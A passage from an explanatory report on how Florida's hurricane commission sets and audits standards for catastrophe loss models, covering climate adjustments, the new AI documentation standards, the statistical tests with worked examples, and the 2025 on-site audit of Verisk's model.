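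This criticism applies to the commission as well as to RMS. Averaging more than a century of storms is also a choice, and it assumes that the climate of 1910 is as relevant to next year as the climate of 2010. The long record is public, it changes slowly, and no company can pick the scientists who produce it. These are good practical reasons for a regulator to prefer it, but they do not show that it gives the best forecast.

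### What standard M-1 now allows

Standard M-1 governs the set of historical storms that a modeling organization uses to calibrate and check its model. The 2025 version allows three choices, and the organization must justify the one it makes:

- the federal record for 1900 to 2024, as it stands;
- that record with other data or corrections, such as a revised intensity for an old storm, but without climate adjustments;
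- either of those with climate adjustments.

A climate adjustment is any change that accounts for a shift in the background climate, whether from natural variability or outside influences. It could therefore include adjustments for the multi-decade cycles behind the near-term models as well as for human-caused warming. An organization may also leave the historical storms unchanged and adjust for climate elsewhere in its model, but it must then submit its storm rates both with and without the adjustment.

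The climate-adjusted option has been in force since at least November 1, 2025. The commission held a workshop on the current state of climatology in September 2022. In its comparison of the 2023 and 2025 standards, the commission marked M-1 as significantly revised but did not identify which sentences were new.

One good reason to make such adjustments explicit is that climate trends may already be built into catastrophe models through the historical data, without the output showing them separately, as a report from the London insurance market noted (Lloyd's, 2014). M-1 requires an organization to describe how an adjustment changes the frequency of Florida landfalls, and auditors will compare the adjusted storms with the federal record. An organization would still have to use current scientific and technical literature to justify a five-year forecast based on a private meeting of experts.

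The historical record often has too few storms to show whether an adjustment is right, especially for the worst hurricanes. Only three Category 5 hurricanes made landfall in Florida from 1900 to 2024. If the true rate was constant, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for it runs from about one every 200 years to one every 14. Pielke's 2012 post reported Weinkle's finding that several models had apparently doubled their estimated probability of a Category 5 strike on Florida since earlier filings. A change that large looks arbitrary to outsiders, but three storms are too few to prove it wrong, so the commission can only judge the reasoning behind it.

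### The two AI standards

Two of the three new standards in 2025 concern AI used to build or run hurricane models. The commission raised the subject at its meeting on January 3, 2025, ten months before adding it to the standards. The Professional Team addressed it in that spring's audits, according to its reports on CoreLogic, Impact Forecasting and the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model.

The 2025 report defines AI as machine learning models that process and generate text, code, data, images, audio or video. This covers a chatbot that writes code, and could also cover a neural network that estimates wind speeds or roof damage, since those estimates are data. It is less clear whether the definition includes older statistical methods that some people call machine learning.

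**G-3, Artificial Intelligence Use**, covers AI in the meteorological, vulnerability and actuarial parts of a model. The modeling organization must document its policy on using AI to project Florida losses, the categories of AI models it uses (such as in-house, proprietary or open source), and what it uses them for. For each use, it must describe data collection, training, how the trained model produces its outputs, and measures of effectiveness.

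**CI-2, Artificial Intelligence-Based Software Engineering**, concerns AI that helps write, test or document the software. It is more detailed. The organization must keep a policy, review it regularly and train staff in it. Its guidelines must cover nine subjects:

- acceptable and prohibited uses of AI;
- quality checks to catch erroneous output;
- incident reporting, monitoring and policy updates;
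- data security and privacy;
- commercial and open-source tools;
- the collection, storage and processing of data;
- accountability within the organization;
- the people or teams responsible for oversight;
- immediate reporting of malfunctions, misuse or breaches.

Most of this information will stay private. G-3 has four audit items and no disclosures. CI-2 has one disclosure, a description of how AI assists with software engineering. The public may therefore learn more about AI that helped write the code than about AI that estimates the damage.

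Both standards regulate documentation and leave most questions of quality to the modeling organization. The organization decides which uses to prohibit and how to measure effectiveness, and neither standard sets a minimum score. CI-2 calls for malfunctions to be reported immediately but does not say that the report must go to the commission. Auditors will review training data, but a modeling organization that relies on a commercial coding assistant may be unable to provide it because the assistant's developer keeps it secret.

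This limited regulation of AI-written code is defensible. The code must pass the same tests as any other code, and standard CI-7 requires staff other than the original developers to perform some of them. The standard does not specify who the original developer is when an AI system wrote the code. Presumably it is the person who directed the system, but if a second employee used the same system to check the work, the check would be less independent than the standard is meant to ensure.

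The approach is weaker for AI that replaces part of the science. A damage model trained mostly on claims from moderate hurricanes could fit those claims well but be badly wrong about a Category 5 storm, for which few claims exist. G-3 requires the organization to describe the data and report measures of effectiveness, but not to test the model on conditions outside the training data. Other standards may catch some errors, for example by requiring results to follow basic physical relationships.

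## Testing a model's numbers

Modeling organizations run most of the commission's quantitative tests themselves and report the results on prescribed forms. They must generate most of these forms with automated scripts. A faulty form can delay a review. The Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology (2023) recorded a problem in generating the table of loss costs by county in its audit report on Karen Clark & Company's model. The auditors could not verify any standard that relied on the affected forms, so the company had to revise its submission and undergo a second review.

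The six statistical standards contain only one numerical limit, as the table drawn from the 2025 report shows.

| Standard | What it tests | Numerical limit |
|---|---|---|
| S-1 | whether the model's results fit historical data | none |
| S-2 | which inputs change the results most | none |
| S-3 | which inputs cause most of the uncertainty | none |
| S-4 | random sampling error in each county | standard error below 2.5 percent of the loss cost |
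| S-5 | modeled losses against insurers' claims | none |
| S-6 | modeled against historical statewide losses per year | none |

The other five use words such as "reasonable" and "unbiased", which leave the decision to the commissioners' judgment.

### Fit to past storms

A modeling organization fits probability distributions to past storms to simulate new ones. Standard S-1 requires the results to agree statistically with the historical data. The organization lists each distribution on Form S-3, along with the years of data it is based on and a p-value, which is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed if the distribution were correct. The commission sets no minimum p-value, but it warns that the chi-square test, a common way of comparing expected and observed counts, may not be rigorous enough.

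The Florida record shows why. The table compares the number of hurricanes that made landfall each year from 1900 to 2024 with two Poisson distributions, which describe independent events that occur at a constant rate. One uses the historical rate of 0.6 hurricanes a year, and the other uses a rate 20% higher.

| Landfalls in a year | Years in the record | Expected at 0.6 a year | Expected at 0.72 a year |
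|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 74 | 68.6 | 60.8 |
| 1 | 31 | 41.2 | 43.8 |
| 2 | 16 | 12.3 | 15.8 |
| 3 or more | 4 | 2.9 | 4.6 |

The p-value is about 0.11 for the historical rate and 0.08 for the higher one. Statisticians usually reject a distribution when the p-value is below 0.05, so both pass, although the higher rate would raise loss costs by about 20 percent. The test would reject a model that doubled the number of hurricanes, but 75 landfalls are too few for any test to be much more precise.

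Modelers can also reconsider their choice of distributions after a model passes. The commission accepted version 5.0 of the public model in 2013. In *Distribution Fits for Various Parameters in the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model*, Oxenyuk, Gulati and colleagues (2023) looked for distributions that better fit the model's yearly hurricane counts, storm sizes and pressure profile shapes. Two of the paper's four authors work on the model.

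### Replication of known losses

Standard S-5 requires a model to estimate losses from past hurricanes "in an unbiased manner". The comparison of estimated and actual losses must use claims from more than two insurers, including Citizens. It must cover Irma (2017), Michael (2018) and Ian (2022), and, as far as data are available, Helene and Milton (2024).

The organization uses Form S-1, which it may keep secret, to compare its results with Citizens' claims, and Form S-4, which is public, to compare them with insurers' claims. Form S-4 requires four comparisons for personal residential policies and one for commercial residential policies, such as those covering condominium buildings. Each comparison breaks the losses down by categories such as construction type, coverage or county. If a model underestimates damage to wood-frame houses, for example, the error should show up in the wood-frame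 figures even if the total looks right.

The organization must use the winds its own model produces for each storm, not a published wind map. The test therefore covers wind and damage together, but it does not measure how often such storms occur.

The standard also does not require the organization to set aside some claims for testing only. Standard V-1 requires it to use insurance claims in developing its damage curves, so it may use the same claims to build a model and then to validate it. Florida International University's public presentation *The Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model Version 8.3* (2025) listed the claims used to develop that model's damage curves. The table shows the personal residential figures for five of the storms, excluding manufactured homes. The last column is calculated from the others.

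| Storm | Insurers | Policies | Claims | Losses | Average per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrew (1992) | 1 | 282,616 | 80,239 | $2,002,178,595 | $25,000 |
| Erin (1995) | 1 | 82,201 | 23,338 | $46,621,879 | $2,000 |
| Charley (2004) | 5 | 1,505,687 | 142,583 | $1,973,456,081 | $13,800 |
| Frances (2004) | 5 | 1,544,965 | 122,293 | $1,341,974,246 | $11,000 |
| Jeanne (2004) | 5 | 1,736,922 | 97,823 | $705,489,675 | $7,200 |

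These samples include many houses but few hurricanes. Andrew has the highest average claim, and all of its claims come from one insurer. If the houses that company insured were unusually weak, the damage curve could be too high at extreme winds, and comparing the curve with the same claims would not reveal the error.

Modeling organizations also use close matches in their marketing. Moody's RMS (2023) advertised that version 23 of its model came within 3 percent of clients' losses for a set of events it displayed, and within 10 percent of industry losses for the hurricanes of 2016 to 2020. The strength of this evidence depends on who picked the storms and how much the modelers had already adjusted the model to fit them.

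Standard A-2 addresses the second problem. It prohibits adjusting one part of a model to make up for an error in another, and a model fails if its builders made an unjustifiable adjustment to match a particular hurricane. A simple damage formula shows what can go wrong. Iman, Johnson and Schroeder (2001), in *Demonstration Uncertainty/Sensitivity Analysis for Modeling Hurricane Effects*, used this one for illustration, where V is the wind speed in miles per hour and is at least 50:

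damage share = ((V − 50) / 90)³

Winds of 100 miles per hour cause 17 percent damage. A hypothetical model whose winds are always 10 percent too low would simulate 90 miles per hour and predict only 9 percent. Its builders could roughly double the damage curve to match the claims from that storm exactly. But in a storm with actual winds of 130 miles per hour, the adjusted model would predict 81 percent damage instead of the correct 70 percent. The two errors cancel only near the wind speed used for the adjustment, so auditors have to examine each part of the model separately, even when the totals match.

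### Historical and modeled yearly losses

Standard S-6 concerns the average annual statewide loss. The organization reports two averages on Form S-5, one from historical hurricanes and one from its simulated hurricanes, with a 95 percent confidence interval for the difference.

The organization produces the historical figure by running past hurricanes through its own model with today's insured property, rather than by using the amount insurers paid. The commission's reference list has 96 hurricanes, including some that passed close to Florida without making landfall. This method makes the Great Miami Hurricane of 1926 comparable with Ian, but the same damage curves then produce both the historical and the simulated averages. If the curves doubled every loss, both averages would double and the ratio between them would not change. Form S-5 can therefore reveal simulated storms that are too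 frequent, too strong or in the wrong places, but finding errors in the damage curves depends on the comparison with claims.

The standard does not require the confidence interval to include zero, and the interval can be very wide. If the standard deviation of yearly losses were three times the average (an invented figure), the standard error of a 125-year average would be 3/√125, or 27 percent of the average, and the 95 percent interval would extend about 53 percent in each direction. A model could then project losses 50 percent above the historical average and still be statistically consistent with it.

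### Losses in the worst years

Form A-8 covers probable maximum losses. The organization sorts its simulated losses into bands and calculates a return period for the average loss in each band. The return period is one divided by the yearly probability of a loss at least that large, so a 5 percent probability gives a return period of 20 years.

The organization also reports losses for yearly probabilities from 20 percent down to 0.1 percent, with a lower and an upper bound for each. It does this for both the total loss in a year and the largest single storm.

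Arithmetic mistakes are easy to spot in these tables because return periods must get longer as losses get larger, and a year's total loss cannot be smaller than the loss from its largest storm. Form S-2 partly overlaps with these tables, and the organization must explain any differences between the two forms. Auditors also review a spreadsheet of the 5,000 worst simulated years.

It is much harder to check whether the figures are right. Even if the true probabilities never changed, a 125-year record would have a 28 percent chance of containing no year as bad as the 1-in-100 loss, and a 61 percent chance of containing none as bad as the 1-in-250 loss. The bounds on Form A-8 help only if the organization has included the important sources of uncertainty. The form requires it to explain how uncertainty in the damage curves affects the bounds.

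### Sampling error

Standard S-4 requires the standard error from simulating a finite number of storms to be less than 2.5 percent of the loss cost in every county.

In a simple simulation, the standard error is the standard deviation of yearly losses divided by the square root of the number of simulated years. If a county's standard deviation is six times its average loss (an invented figure), the organization needs (6/0.025)², or 57,600, simulated years to bring the standard error down to 2.5% of the average loss. The public model uses more than 60,000. Organizations may also use methods that need fewer years, such as simulating more of the rare, severe storms and giving each one less weight.

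Auditors look specifically at Nassau County, in Florida's northeastern corner. Hurricanes rarely make landfall there, so its average probably depends on relatively few simulated storms.

This is the easiest standard to enforce because an organization can usually meet it with more computing time. But the limit does not apply to probable maximum losses. In a 60,000-year simulation, only about six years exceed the 1-in-10,000 loss that Form S-2 requires.

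### Sensitivity and uncertainty analysis

Standard S-2 requires a sensitivity analysis, which identifies the inputs that most affect the size of the losses. Standard S-3 requires an uncertainty analysis, which measures how much each input contributes to the spread of the results. In both analyses, an organization must vary the inputs together, because changing one at a time can miss interactions between them.

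Form S-6 prescribes a detailed version. It uses three hypothetical hurricanes, of categories 1, 3 and 5, that travel due west and make landfall near Miami Beach. For each category the organization runs 100 storms with different combinations of six inputs:

- **Central pressure:** lower pressure generally means stronger winds. The range for category 5 is 900 to 920 millibars.
- **Radius of maximum wind:** the distance from the storm's center to its strongest winds, from 5 to 25 miles in category 5 and 12 to 40 in category 1.
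- **Forward speed:** 10 to 20 miles per hour.
- **Wind shape:** a parameter for the wind pattern around the center, for which each organization uses its own range.
- **Conversion factor:** the ratio of surface winds to the winds higher up, from 0.80 to 0.95.
- **Far-field pressure:** the air pressure outside the storm, from 1,006 to 1,020 millibars.

An organization may add another input or adapt these to its model. The commission chooses the combinations by Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each input's distribution into 100 equally likely slices and uses one value from each. This covers the whole range with few runs. Helton and Davis (2001) found in tests that such samples tended to give more stable results than purely random ones (*Illustration of Sampling-Based Methods for Uncertainty and Sensitivity Analysis*).

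The storms cross a grid with points about three miles apart, 682 of them on land. Each land point has the same imaginary house, a one-story masonry building from 1995 with no shutters, insured for $100,000 with no deductible. For each storm, the organization adds up the damage to all the houses and divides it by their total insured value of $68.2 million.

It then calculates two measures for each input. The **standardized regression coefficient** comes from a linear regression of the loss on all the inputs. It measures how many standard deviations the loss changes when one input rises by one standard deviation and the others stay the same. A negative coefficient means the loss falls as the input rises.

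The **expected percentage reduction** is the share of the variance in losses that would disappear, on average, if the true value of one input were known. For a loss Y and an input X, it is:

100 × Var(E[Y | X]) / Var(Y)

Here E[Y | X] is the average loss at a given value of X, and Var is the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

#### A worked example

Suppose a model has only two inputs and the organization runs four storms. All the numbers are invented.

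| Storm | Radius of maximum wind | Conversion factor | Loss (percent of insured value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 miles | 0.80 | 4 |
| B | 10 miles | 0.90 | 6 |
| C | 20 miles | 0.80 | 10 |
| D | 20 miles | 0.90 | 16 |

The average loss is 9 percent. The variance is the average squared distance from 9, which is (25 + 9 + 1 + 49)/4 = 21, so the standard deviation is about 4.58.

The average loss is 5 for the smaller radius and 13 for the larger one, an increase of 0.8 for each mile. The standard deviation is 5 miles for the radius and 4.58 for the loss, so the radius has a standardized regression coefficient of 0.8 × 5/4.58, or 0.87. The same calculation gives 0.44 for the conversion factor.

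To find the expected percentage reduction, the organization reruns the model with the conversion factor fixed at its average of 0.85. Suppose the losses are now 5 for the smaller radius and 13 for the larger. Their variance is 16, so the reduction for the radius is 16/21, or 76 percent. With the radius fixed at 15 miles, suppose the losses are 7 and 11. Their variance is 4, so the reduction for the conversion factor is 4/21, or 19 percent.

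The two reductions add up to 95 percent. The other 5 percent comes from an interaction between the inputs. A higher conversion factor adds 2 points to the loss from a small storm but 6 points to the loss from a large one. Someone who started with storm A, changed one input at a time and added the effects would predict a loss of 12 for storm D instead of 16.

#### What the demonstration found

The 2025 report includes results from a demonstration that used a substitute damage curve from the Professional Team, not a submitted model. The report warns that a real model's results may differ a lot. The table lists the coefficients first, then the expected percentage reductions.

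| Input | Coefficient, category 1 | Category 3 | Category 5 | Reduction, category 1 | Category 3 | Category 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Central pressure | −0.39 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 14.2% | 5.3% | 2.8% |
| Radius of maximum wind | 0.44 | 0.70 | 0.94 | 16.9% | 43.7% | 88.7% |
| Forward speed | 0.07 | −0.05 | −0.04 | 0.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| Wind shape | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.11 | 37.6% | 12.1% | 1.7% |
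| Conversion factor | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.34 | 15.0% | 15.7% | 12.8% |
| Far-field pressure | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1.4% | 0.8% | 0.7% |

The wind shape contributes most to the uncertainty in a category 1 storm, while the radius accounts for almost all of it in a category 5 storm. This is probably because houses near the center of a category 5 storm suffer severe damage regardless, so the total depends on how many houses are that close. A modeler who wants to reduce the uncertainty for category 5 storms should therefore study their radius first.

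The two measures largely agree. For a linear model with independent inputs, the expected percentage reduction is 100 times the square of the coefficient. For the radius in category 5, that would be 88.3 percent, close to the reported 88.7. The reductions add up to 86, 78 and 107 percent for the three categories, so the substitute model is not perfectly linear. The pressures and radii of the category 5 storms are also correlated, which can push the total above 100.

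#### Where the method came from

On October 15, 2001, Ronald Iman, Mark Johnson and Tom Schroeder presented the method to the commission, which had funded their work. They used a simple wind model with four inputs and said their goal was to demonstrate the analysis rather than to build a better hurricane model. They argued that the analysis could find programming mistakes and help explain why different models produce different results. The 2025 instructions refer modeling organizations to a September 2001 document by the same three people for how to calculate both measures.

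Iman, Johnson and Schroeder published the work in two articles the next year, 2002. *Assessing Hurricane Effects. Part 1* covered sensitivity, and *Part 2* covered uncertainty. Mark Johnson now leads the Professional Team, so the auditors have an expert on the test, but he also has a professional stake in it.

Iman and Johnson returned to the subject with Charles Watson after Hurricane Charley. Their 2005 paper, *Sensitivity Analysis for Computer Model Projections of Hurricane Losses*, described how loss estimates rose from $2–3 billion as the storm approached, briefly reaching $50 billion when it seemed to be heading for the Tampa Bay area. Much of the uncertainty in these estimates was about the storm's path. Form S-6 leaves out that uncertainty because all of its storms follow the same line. It also leaves out how often hurricanes occur and how damage varies between types of houses.

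The form's results also depend on the ranges the commission chose for the inputs. Widening the range for central pressure would make pressure look more important even if the model stayed the same. Form S-6 is therefore most useful for comparing models run on the same storms and for finding strange behavior, such as losses that fall when central pressure drops, but it cannot show that a model's total uncertainty is right.

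#### Who must complete Form S-6

Under the 2025 standards, the commission requires new modeling organizations to complete Form S-6. An existing organization must complete it only if it has changed its wind model in a way that could affect the conclusions of the sensitivity analysis. Otherwise the auditors review the organization's own sensitivity and uncertainty analyses.

The commission has decided that every organization must submit the form under the 2027 standards and under at least every second revision after that. This would apply to all six organizations with accepted models if they submit again. It will give auditors a recent set of results from the same storms, which they can't count on while whether an organization must submit the form depends on what it has changed.

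### Logic tests on imaginary houses

Standard A-8 requires that, with everything else constant, loss costs do not rise with better construction, more wind protection or stricter enforcement of the building code. They must fall as the deductible rises.

Other relationships have to hold only "in general". Masonry houses should have lower loss costs than wood-frame ones, newer houses lower than older ones, inland counties lower than coastal ones, and northern counties lower than southern ones. The looser wording makes sense because geography creates exceptions. The Panhandle is in northern Florida, for example, but Hurricane Michael hit it as a Category 5.

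Form A-6 tests some of these relationships on imaginary houses. The organization calculates loss costs for the same houses at prescribed locations and shows how the results change with the deductible, year of construction, building strength and number of stories. Suppose a model gives a weak frame house from 1980 a loss cost of $4.10 and a strong one from 2007 at the same location a loss cost of $4.60. The older, weaker house should have the higher loss cost, so the modelers may have swapped two damage curves or fitted one to too few claims.

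The organization also maps the loss costs of a strong frame house across the state and plots them against distance from the coast. The standard prohibits large changes in loss cost where the risk is nearly the same, so a sudden jump between neighboring points could reveal an error in the terrain or location data.

Organizations may keep Form A-6 secret. In 2023 the Professional Team listed the form's results for discussion in the closed meetings on two models, Karen Clark & Company's and ARA's, the latter covered in the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *ARA Professional Team Report* (2023).

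These tests need no historical losses, so they work even for houses and locations with no claims. But they check the order of the loss costs much better than their size. A model that doubled every loss cost in Florida would keep them in the right order. A model that reduced the loss cost by 1 percent for shutters when the correct reduction was 30 percent would also keep the right order, but the homeowner who paid for the shutters would get almost no credit for them.

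## Auditing a model at the modeling organization

A modeling organization fills in its own forms, so the commission needs to know whether the numbers came from the model that insurers will use and whether that model works as the submission describes. The Professional Team checks both during an on-site review, which usually takes four days. The rules below come from the 2025 report and will govern the 2027 reviews.

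### Before the visit

The notification letter declares the model ready, gives the exact version of the model and of each software platform that runs it, and explains any caveats to the expert certifications.

The certifications are seven signed forms. Specialists such as a meteorologist, a statistician and an actuary sign six of them to certify the model and the submission. The engineer who signs must now hold a Florida license. An editor signs the seventh form to certify that they personally reviewed the submission.

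The submission must include evidence for each standard. Restating the standard does not count, and an organization cannot answer a disclosure merely by promising to show the auditors something later. The Professional Team reads the submissions and lists missing or inadequate responses, called deficiencies. The commission reviews the list at a January meeting and sets a deadline for corrections. An organization that misses the deadline is out of the review and must wait for the next revision of the standards, normally two years later.

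The commission cited 13 deficiencies in January 2025, when it reviewed submissions under the 2023 standards. The table draws on six audit reports from that cycle: the Florida Commission on Hurricane Loss Projection Methodology's *Professional Team Report* (2025) on Verisk and the companion reports on Cotality, the public model, Moody's, Impact Forecasting and Karen Clark & Company.

| Modeling organization | Deficiencies | Missing material |
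|---|---|---|
| Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model | 4 | reasons for the assumptions behind two forms, a response on Form A-2, a definition on Form S-4 |
| Verisk | 3 | analyses of losses from Irma and Michael, part of an answer on damage curves, the number of damage curves |
| Cotality | 3 | the name of its primary platform, four forms for a second platform, a definition on Form S-4 |
| Moody's | 2 | any response to standard M-1, a definition on Form S-4 |
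| Impact Forecasting | 1 | values for some cells of Form M-1 |
| Karen Clark & Company | 0 | none |

Three organizations left out the same definition on Form S-4, which suggests that the instructions were unclear. All five organizations with deficiencies corrected them on time. Every deficiency listed was an omission, so this stage mainly checks whether answers are complete rather than whether they are correct.

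An organization that finds a material error of its own before the visit must immediately tell the commission's chair in writing. It must explain the error and its cause, how and when it found the error, how it corrected it, and how it will prevent similar errors. The chair assesses the severity with at least three auditors and may postpone the visit. If the visit goes ahead, the corrected documents must arrive at least 14 days before it, or the auditors cannot verify the affected standards during that visit.

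The auditors also send a pre-visit letter with questions about the particular submission. The 2025 letter to Verisk had 34 questions. The auditors asked why wood-frame houses had lower average loss costs than masonry houses in several counties, the reverse of the usual pattern. Verisk explained that the masonry houses there were more likely to predate the Florida Building Code, and the auditors looked at the share of homes built before and after 2001. The auditors also asked why loss costs had changed differently in neighboring Pasco and Hillsborough counties. The reason was that the population center of one ZIP Code had shifted across the county line.

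The organization gets at least two months' notice of the dates and may ask for one conference call to clarify the letter. This gives it time to rehearse, but also to find the right data and people. The auditors can still ask about anything else when they arrive.

### At the modeling organization

After an opening briefing, an organization with an accepted model presents what has changed since that version, while a new organization has to explain every component. The organization then goes through the standards group by group, answering the pre-visit questions and showing the material each audit item requires. The auditors concentrate on the changes but also select some unchanged parts to review.

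Several rules make it harder to fake a good result. The best known concerns live runs, which take place under the auditors' control and supervision. The 2025 report explains that an organization might otherwise "recalibrate the hurricane model solely for producing desirable results". Suppose a company's commercial model overestimates losses inland. The company could adjust a private copy until the forms looked right, submit those forms, and keep selling the original. Running the commercial version in front of the auditors would reveal that its numbers differ from those on the forms.

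A live run would not expose a company that had made the same unjustified adjustment to the commercial version. Auditors have to examine the code, the data and the reasons for each change to find such an adjustment. It is also not entirely clear from the published record how extensive the live runs are. The Verisk report describes live demonstrations of the template that insurers use for Florida rate filings, which restricts insurers to approved settings. It does not describe auditors rerunning the loss cost tables in the submission.

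Code review is better documented. Auditors may ask for any code or data, and the organization must keep it readily available. At Verisk, the auditors followed a change in the treatment of roof age from a flowchart through the written requirements and the design to the source code. They also checked how variables in the documented equations matched names in the program. A mismatch could mean the submission describes a formula the software does not use.

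The custodian responsible for each component, or a designated substitute, must be available during the visit. This prevents a sales team from answering for the engineers. The auditors also question the people who signed the certifications. Two actuaries had signed for Verisk, an outside reviewer and an employee, and the auditors asked each how he had satisfied himself that the results were actuarially sound.

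The organization must also have available all insurance claims data it has received or newly processed since its last submission, including claims it did not use in the model. Without this rule, it could show only the claims that fit the model. The protection is incomplete because some insurers restrict the use of their data through nondisclosure agreements. Verisk left such claims out of its validation, along with claims that insurers were still reviewing. It had no new claims for individual locations from Hurricane Ian, so it compared its results with industry totals by county. County totals can show whether a model's losses are too high or too low overall, but they are little help in checking whether the model treats old roofs correctly.

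When an organization replaces a form, it must also supply a second version that shows the difference between the old and new values in every cell. Its spreadsheets must contain the numbers at full precision, even where the published form rounds them. A reviewer can then see whether correcting one figure also changed others.

### Findings and follow-up

The auditors give feedback throughout the visit. If they find that the model fails a standard, the organization can correct the problem during the visit, and the auditors review the correction before deciding whether to verify the standard.

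If the problem takes longer to fix, the organization has seven days after the visit to request an additional verification review. It then has 60 days to submit the revised documents, which must arrive at least a week before all or part of the audit team returns. An organization that discovers another discrepancy after this second review must ask the commission for a third at a public meeting.

An organization that disagrees with the auditors can take its case to the commission or withdraw, as Risk Management Solutions did in 2007. If it withdraws, it must wait for the next revision of the standards.

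Two of the seven models audited in 2023 needed an additional review. Karen Clark & Company had to correct the faulty county loss costs, and the auditors returned three months after the first visit. Verisk had its first review from March 20 to 23 and its second on November 2 and 3.

At the end of a visit, the auditors hold an exit briefing and give the organization a draft of their report. The organization can correct factual errors and remove trade secrets. If the two sides disagree about whether a statement is a factual error, the report keeps it but introduces it with "In the opinion of the Professional Team".

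The final report lists the participants and the main changes to the model, reproduces the pre-visit letter, and states whether the organization has corrected its deficiencies. It marks each standard as verified or not and describes the material that supported each decision. It also recommends items for the commission's closed meeting and must explain any disagreement among the auditors.

Most comments in these reports start with "Reviewed" or "Discussed", and the two words seem to indicate different strengths of evidence. "Reviewed" generally means that the auditors saw a document, a calculation or some code, while "Discussed" often means only that they heard an explanation. For example, the auditors of Verisk's model "discussed" that the company had not used AI to develop it, and their report mentions no check of that statement.

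### The 2025 audit of Verisk's model

Verisk submitted version 3.0.0 of its hurricane model on October 29, 2024. A team of five auditors, one for each discipline, reviewed it on site from March 24 to 27, 2025, and online on April 3. Mark Johnson led the team. A second meteorologist observed, and two members of the commission attended. Forty-eight people took part for Verisk, including three outside reviewers.

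The new version raised average statewide loss costs by 8.1 percent, mostly because Verisk had updated its historical and simulated storms. The table shows the problems that came up and what happened to each.

| Problem | How it emerged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Three incomplete answers in the submission | deficiency review in January | Verisk supplied the material by the deadline |
| Wrong set of historical storms behind Forms S-4, S-5, A-2 and A-3 | Verisk reported it, after a pre-visit question about odd changes in losses | Verisk sent corrected forms on March 20 |
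| Error in Form V-1 for the previous, already accepted model | Verisk notified the commission on March 18 | the auditors reviewed corrected values |
| Separate error in Form V-1 for the new model | discovered during the visit | Verisk corrected the form during the review |
| Doubts about the order of steps in the surface wind calculation | raised by the auditors during the visit | the auditors checked the code, added a day and still disagreed |

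#### The wrong storms

The pre-visit letter included a question about why losses from a 1915 hurricane and from Alma and Inez, both in 1966, differed from those in the accepted model. Verisk explained that it had imported the wrong set of historical storms when it produced the forms. The model had not changed, but Form S-5 compares simulated and historical losses, and that comparison is of little use if the historical storms are wrong.

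Verisk's corrected forms arrived four days before the visit, and the auditors verified every standard that relied on them. The 2025 rules, which apply to the next cycle, require corrections to material errors 14 days before the visit. If the commission enforces the rules strictly, a similar mistake in 2027 could force a second review.

The cause of the error is more worrying than the error itself, because Verisk repeated much the same kind of mistake after making real improvements. Five of the auditors' 34 questions followed up on improvements recorded in the 2023 audit report, covering documentation, training, coding standards, automated forms and software tests, and Verisk showed progress on all five. It had written new scripts to produce the actuarial forms, for instance, but its staff still loaded the historical storms by hand, which caused the errors in all four forms. The company said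 it planned to automate that step.

#### The order of the wind calculation

The argument over winds was harder to settle. To estimate the wind at a house, Verisk's model starts with the wind higher in the storm and applies several adjustments, including one for the storm's lopsided shape and one for friction with the ground. The order of these adjustments affects the result only if some multiply the wind speed and others add to it.

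In an invented example, a storm has surface winds of 100 miles per hour, its forward motion adds 10, and friction from rough ground reduces the wind by a fifth. Applying friction last gives (100 + 10) × 0.8, or 88 miles per hour. Applying it before adding the forward motion gives 100 × 0.8 + 10, or 90. Under the simple damage formula that Iman, Johnson and Schroeder used for illustration, the extra two miles per hour would raise the damage from 7.5 to 8.8 percent of the building's value, an increase of about 17 percent.

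The auditors read the source code and confirmed that the program followed the order in Verisk's documentation. They also examined a test in which changing the order produced higher winds. Against about 1,900 observations from 39 storms, the altered version had larger errors and more bias than the original. This supports Verisk's choice less strongly than it seems to, because the company had calibrated part of its friction calculation to observations. Unless it recalibrated the model after changing the order, the altered version was likely to fit worse even if its physics were better.

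The auditors had not reached a consensus when the visit was due to end on March 27, so the commission's chair allowed another day. They discussed the winds again on April 3 but, according to the report, still had "disparate opinions" on whether to verify standard M-2, which requires methods based on current scientific and technical literature. The report nevertheless marks M-2 as verified, like every other standard, and refers the issue to the commission's closed meeting. It does not explain the disagreement or identify who was on each side.

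Marking a standard as verified is misleading when the people verifying it disagree. A third category for disputed standards would be more accurate, and the report could describe the dispute in general terms without revealing trade secrets.

The commission scheduled four and a quarter hours for Verisk's model on June 12. It accepted the model, according to Intelligent Insurer's *Florida okays all six bidders in hurricane model review* (2025).

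### What audits usually catch

The auditors found a similar mistake at Karen Clark & Company in February 2025. Because of an error in a manual step, the company had left out demand surge when it calculated losses from historical storms, and it had to revise Forms A-2 and A-3. The auditors reviewed how the error had happened and what the company had done to prevent another. They confirmed that the error had not affected the model, the software platform or the other forms.

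At Florida International University, the auditors reviewed a corrected flowchart of how the modelers keep their data, code and documents consistent. Some of the original labels were not relevant to the hurricane model. The fault was minor, but the process shown in the chart was meant to prevent such inconsistencies.

These cases suggest that audits mostly catch errors in the evidence about a model rather than in the model itself. This may be because the models have been through many audits and their worst faults are gone, or because a wrong number in a table is much easier to recognize than a wrong assumption about how roofs fail. It is unclear from the reports which explanation matters more, because nobody has published a list of the faults that the auditors missed.

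Audits sometimes examine the software. In their 2025 questions to Verisk, the auditors referred to tests meant to catch "implementation errors" in its platform earlier, an improvement dating from the 2023 audit. Verisk responded with broader tests, including tests of the order in which the platform adds up losses. Mistakes of that kind could change the losses an insurer calculates, so they matter more than an error on a form.

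### The limits on the auditors' role

Auditors may respond to a correction that the modeling organization proposes, but they may not tell it how to fix a fault. This can waste time if the organization guesses wrong, but the rule is justified because an auditor who designed a repair would have to audit their own work. Auditors have also seen the inside of competing models, so their advice could pass one company's methods to another.

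The ban on judging whether a model is appropriate is harder to defend, because many standards require that kind of judgment. An auditor who verifies that a damage curve is "theoretically sound", or that the use of old data is "justifiable", has formed an opinion about the model's quality. Under the rules, the team determines whether, "in its opinion", the model complies with the standards.

Still, some choices belong to the commission. Karen Clark & Company increased the intensity of past hurricanes to reflect the warming since they made landfall, while Verisk made no climate adjustment. The standards allow both. Auditors can check whether each company did what it described and used the data it cited. But which approach should influence Florida's insurance prices depends partly on how much caution homeowners should pay for, and a public body that votes on the record is better suited to decide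 that than a team of contractors.

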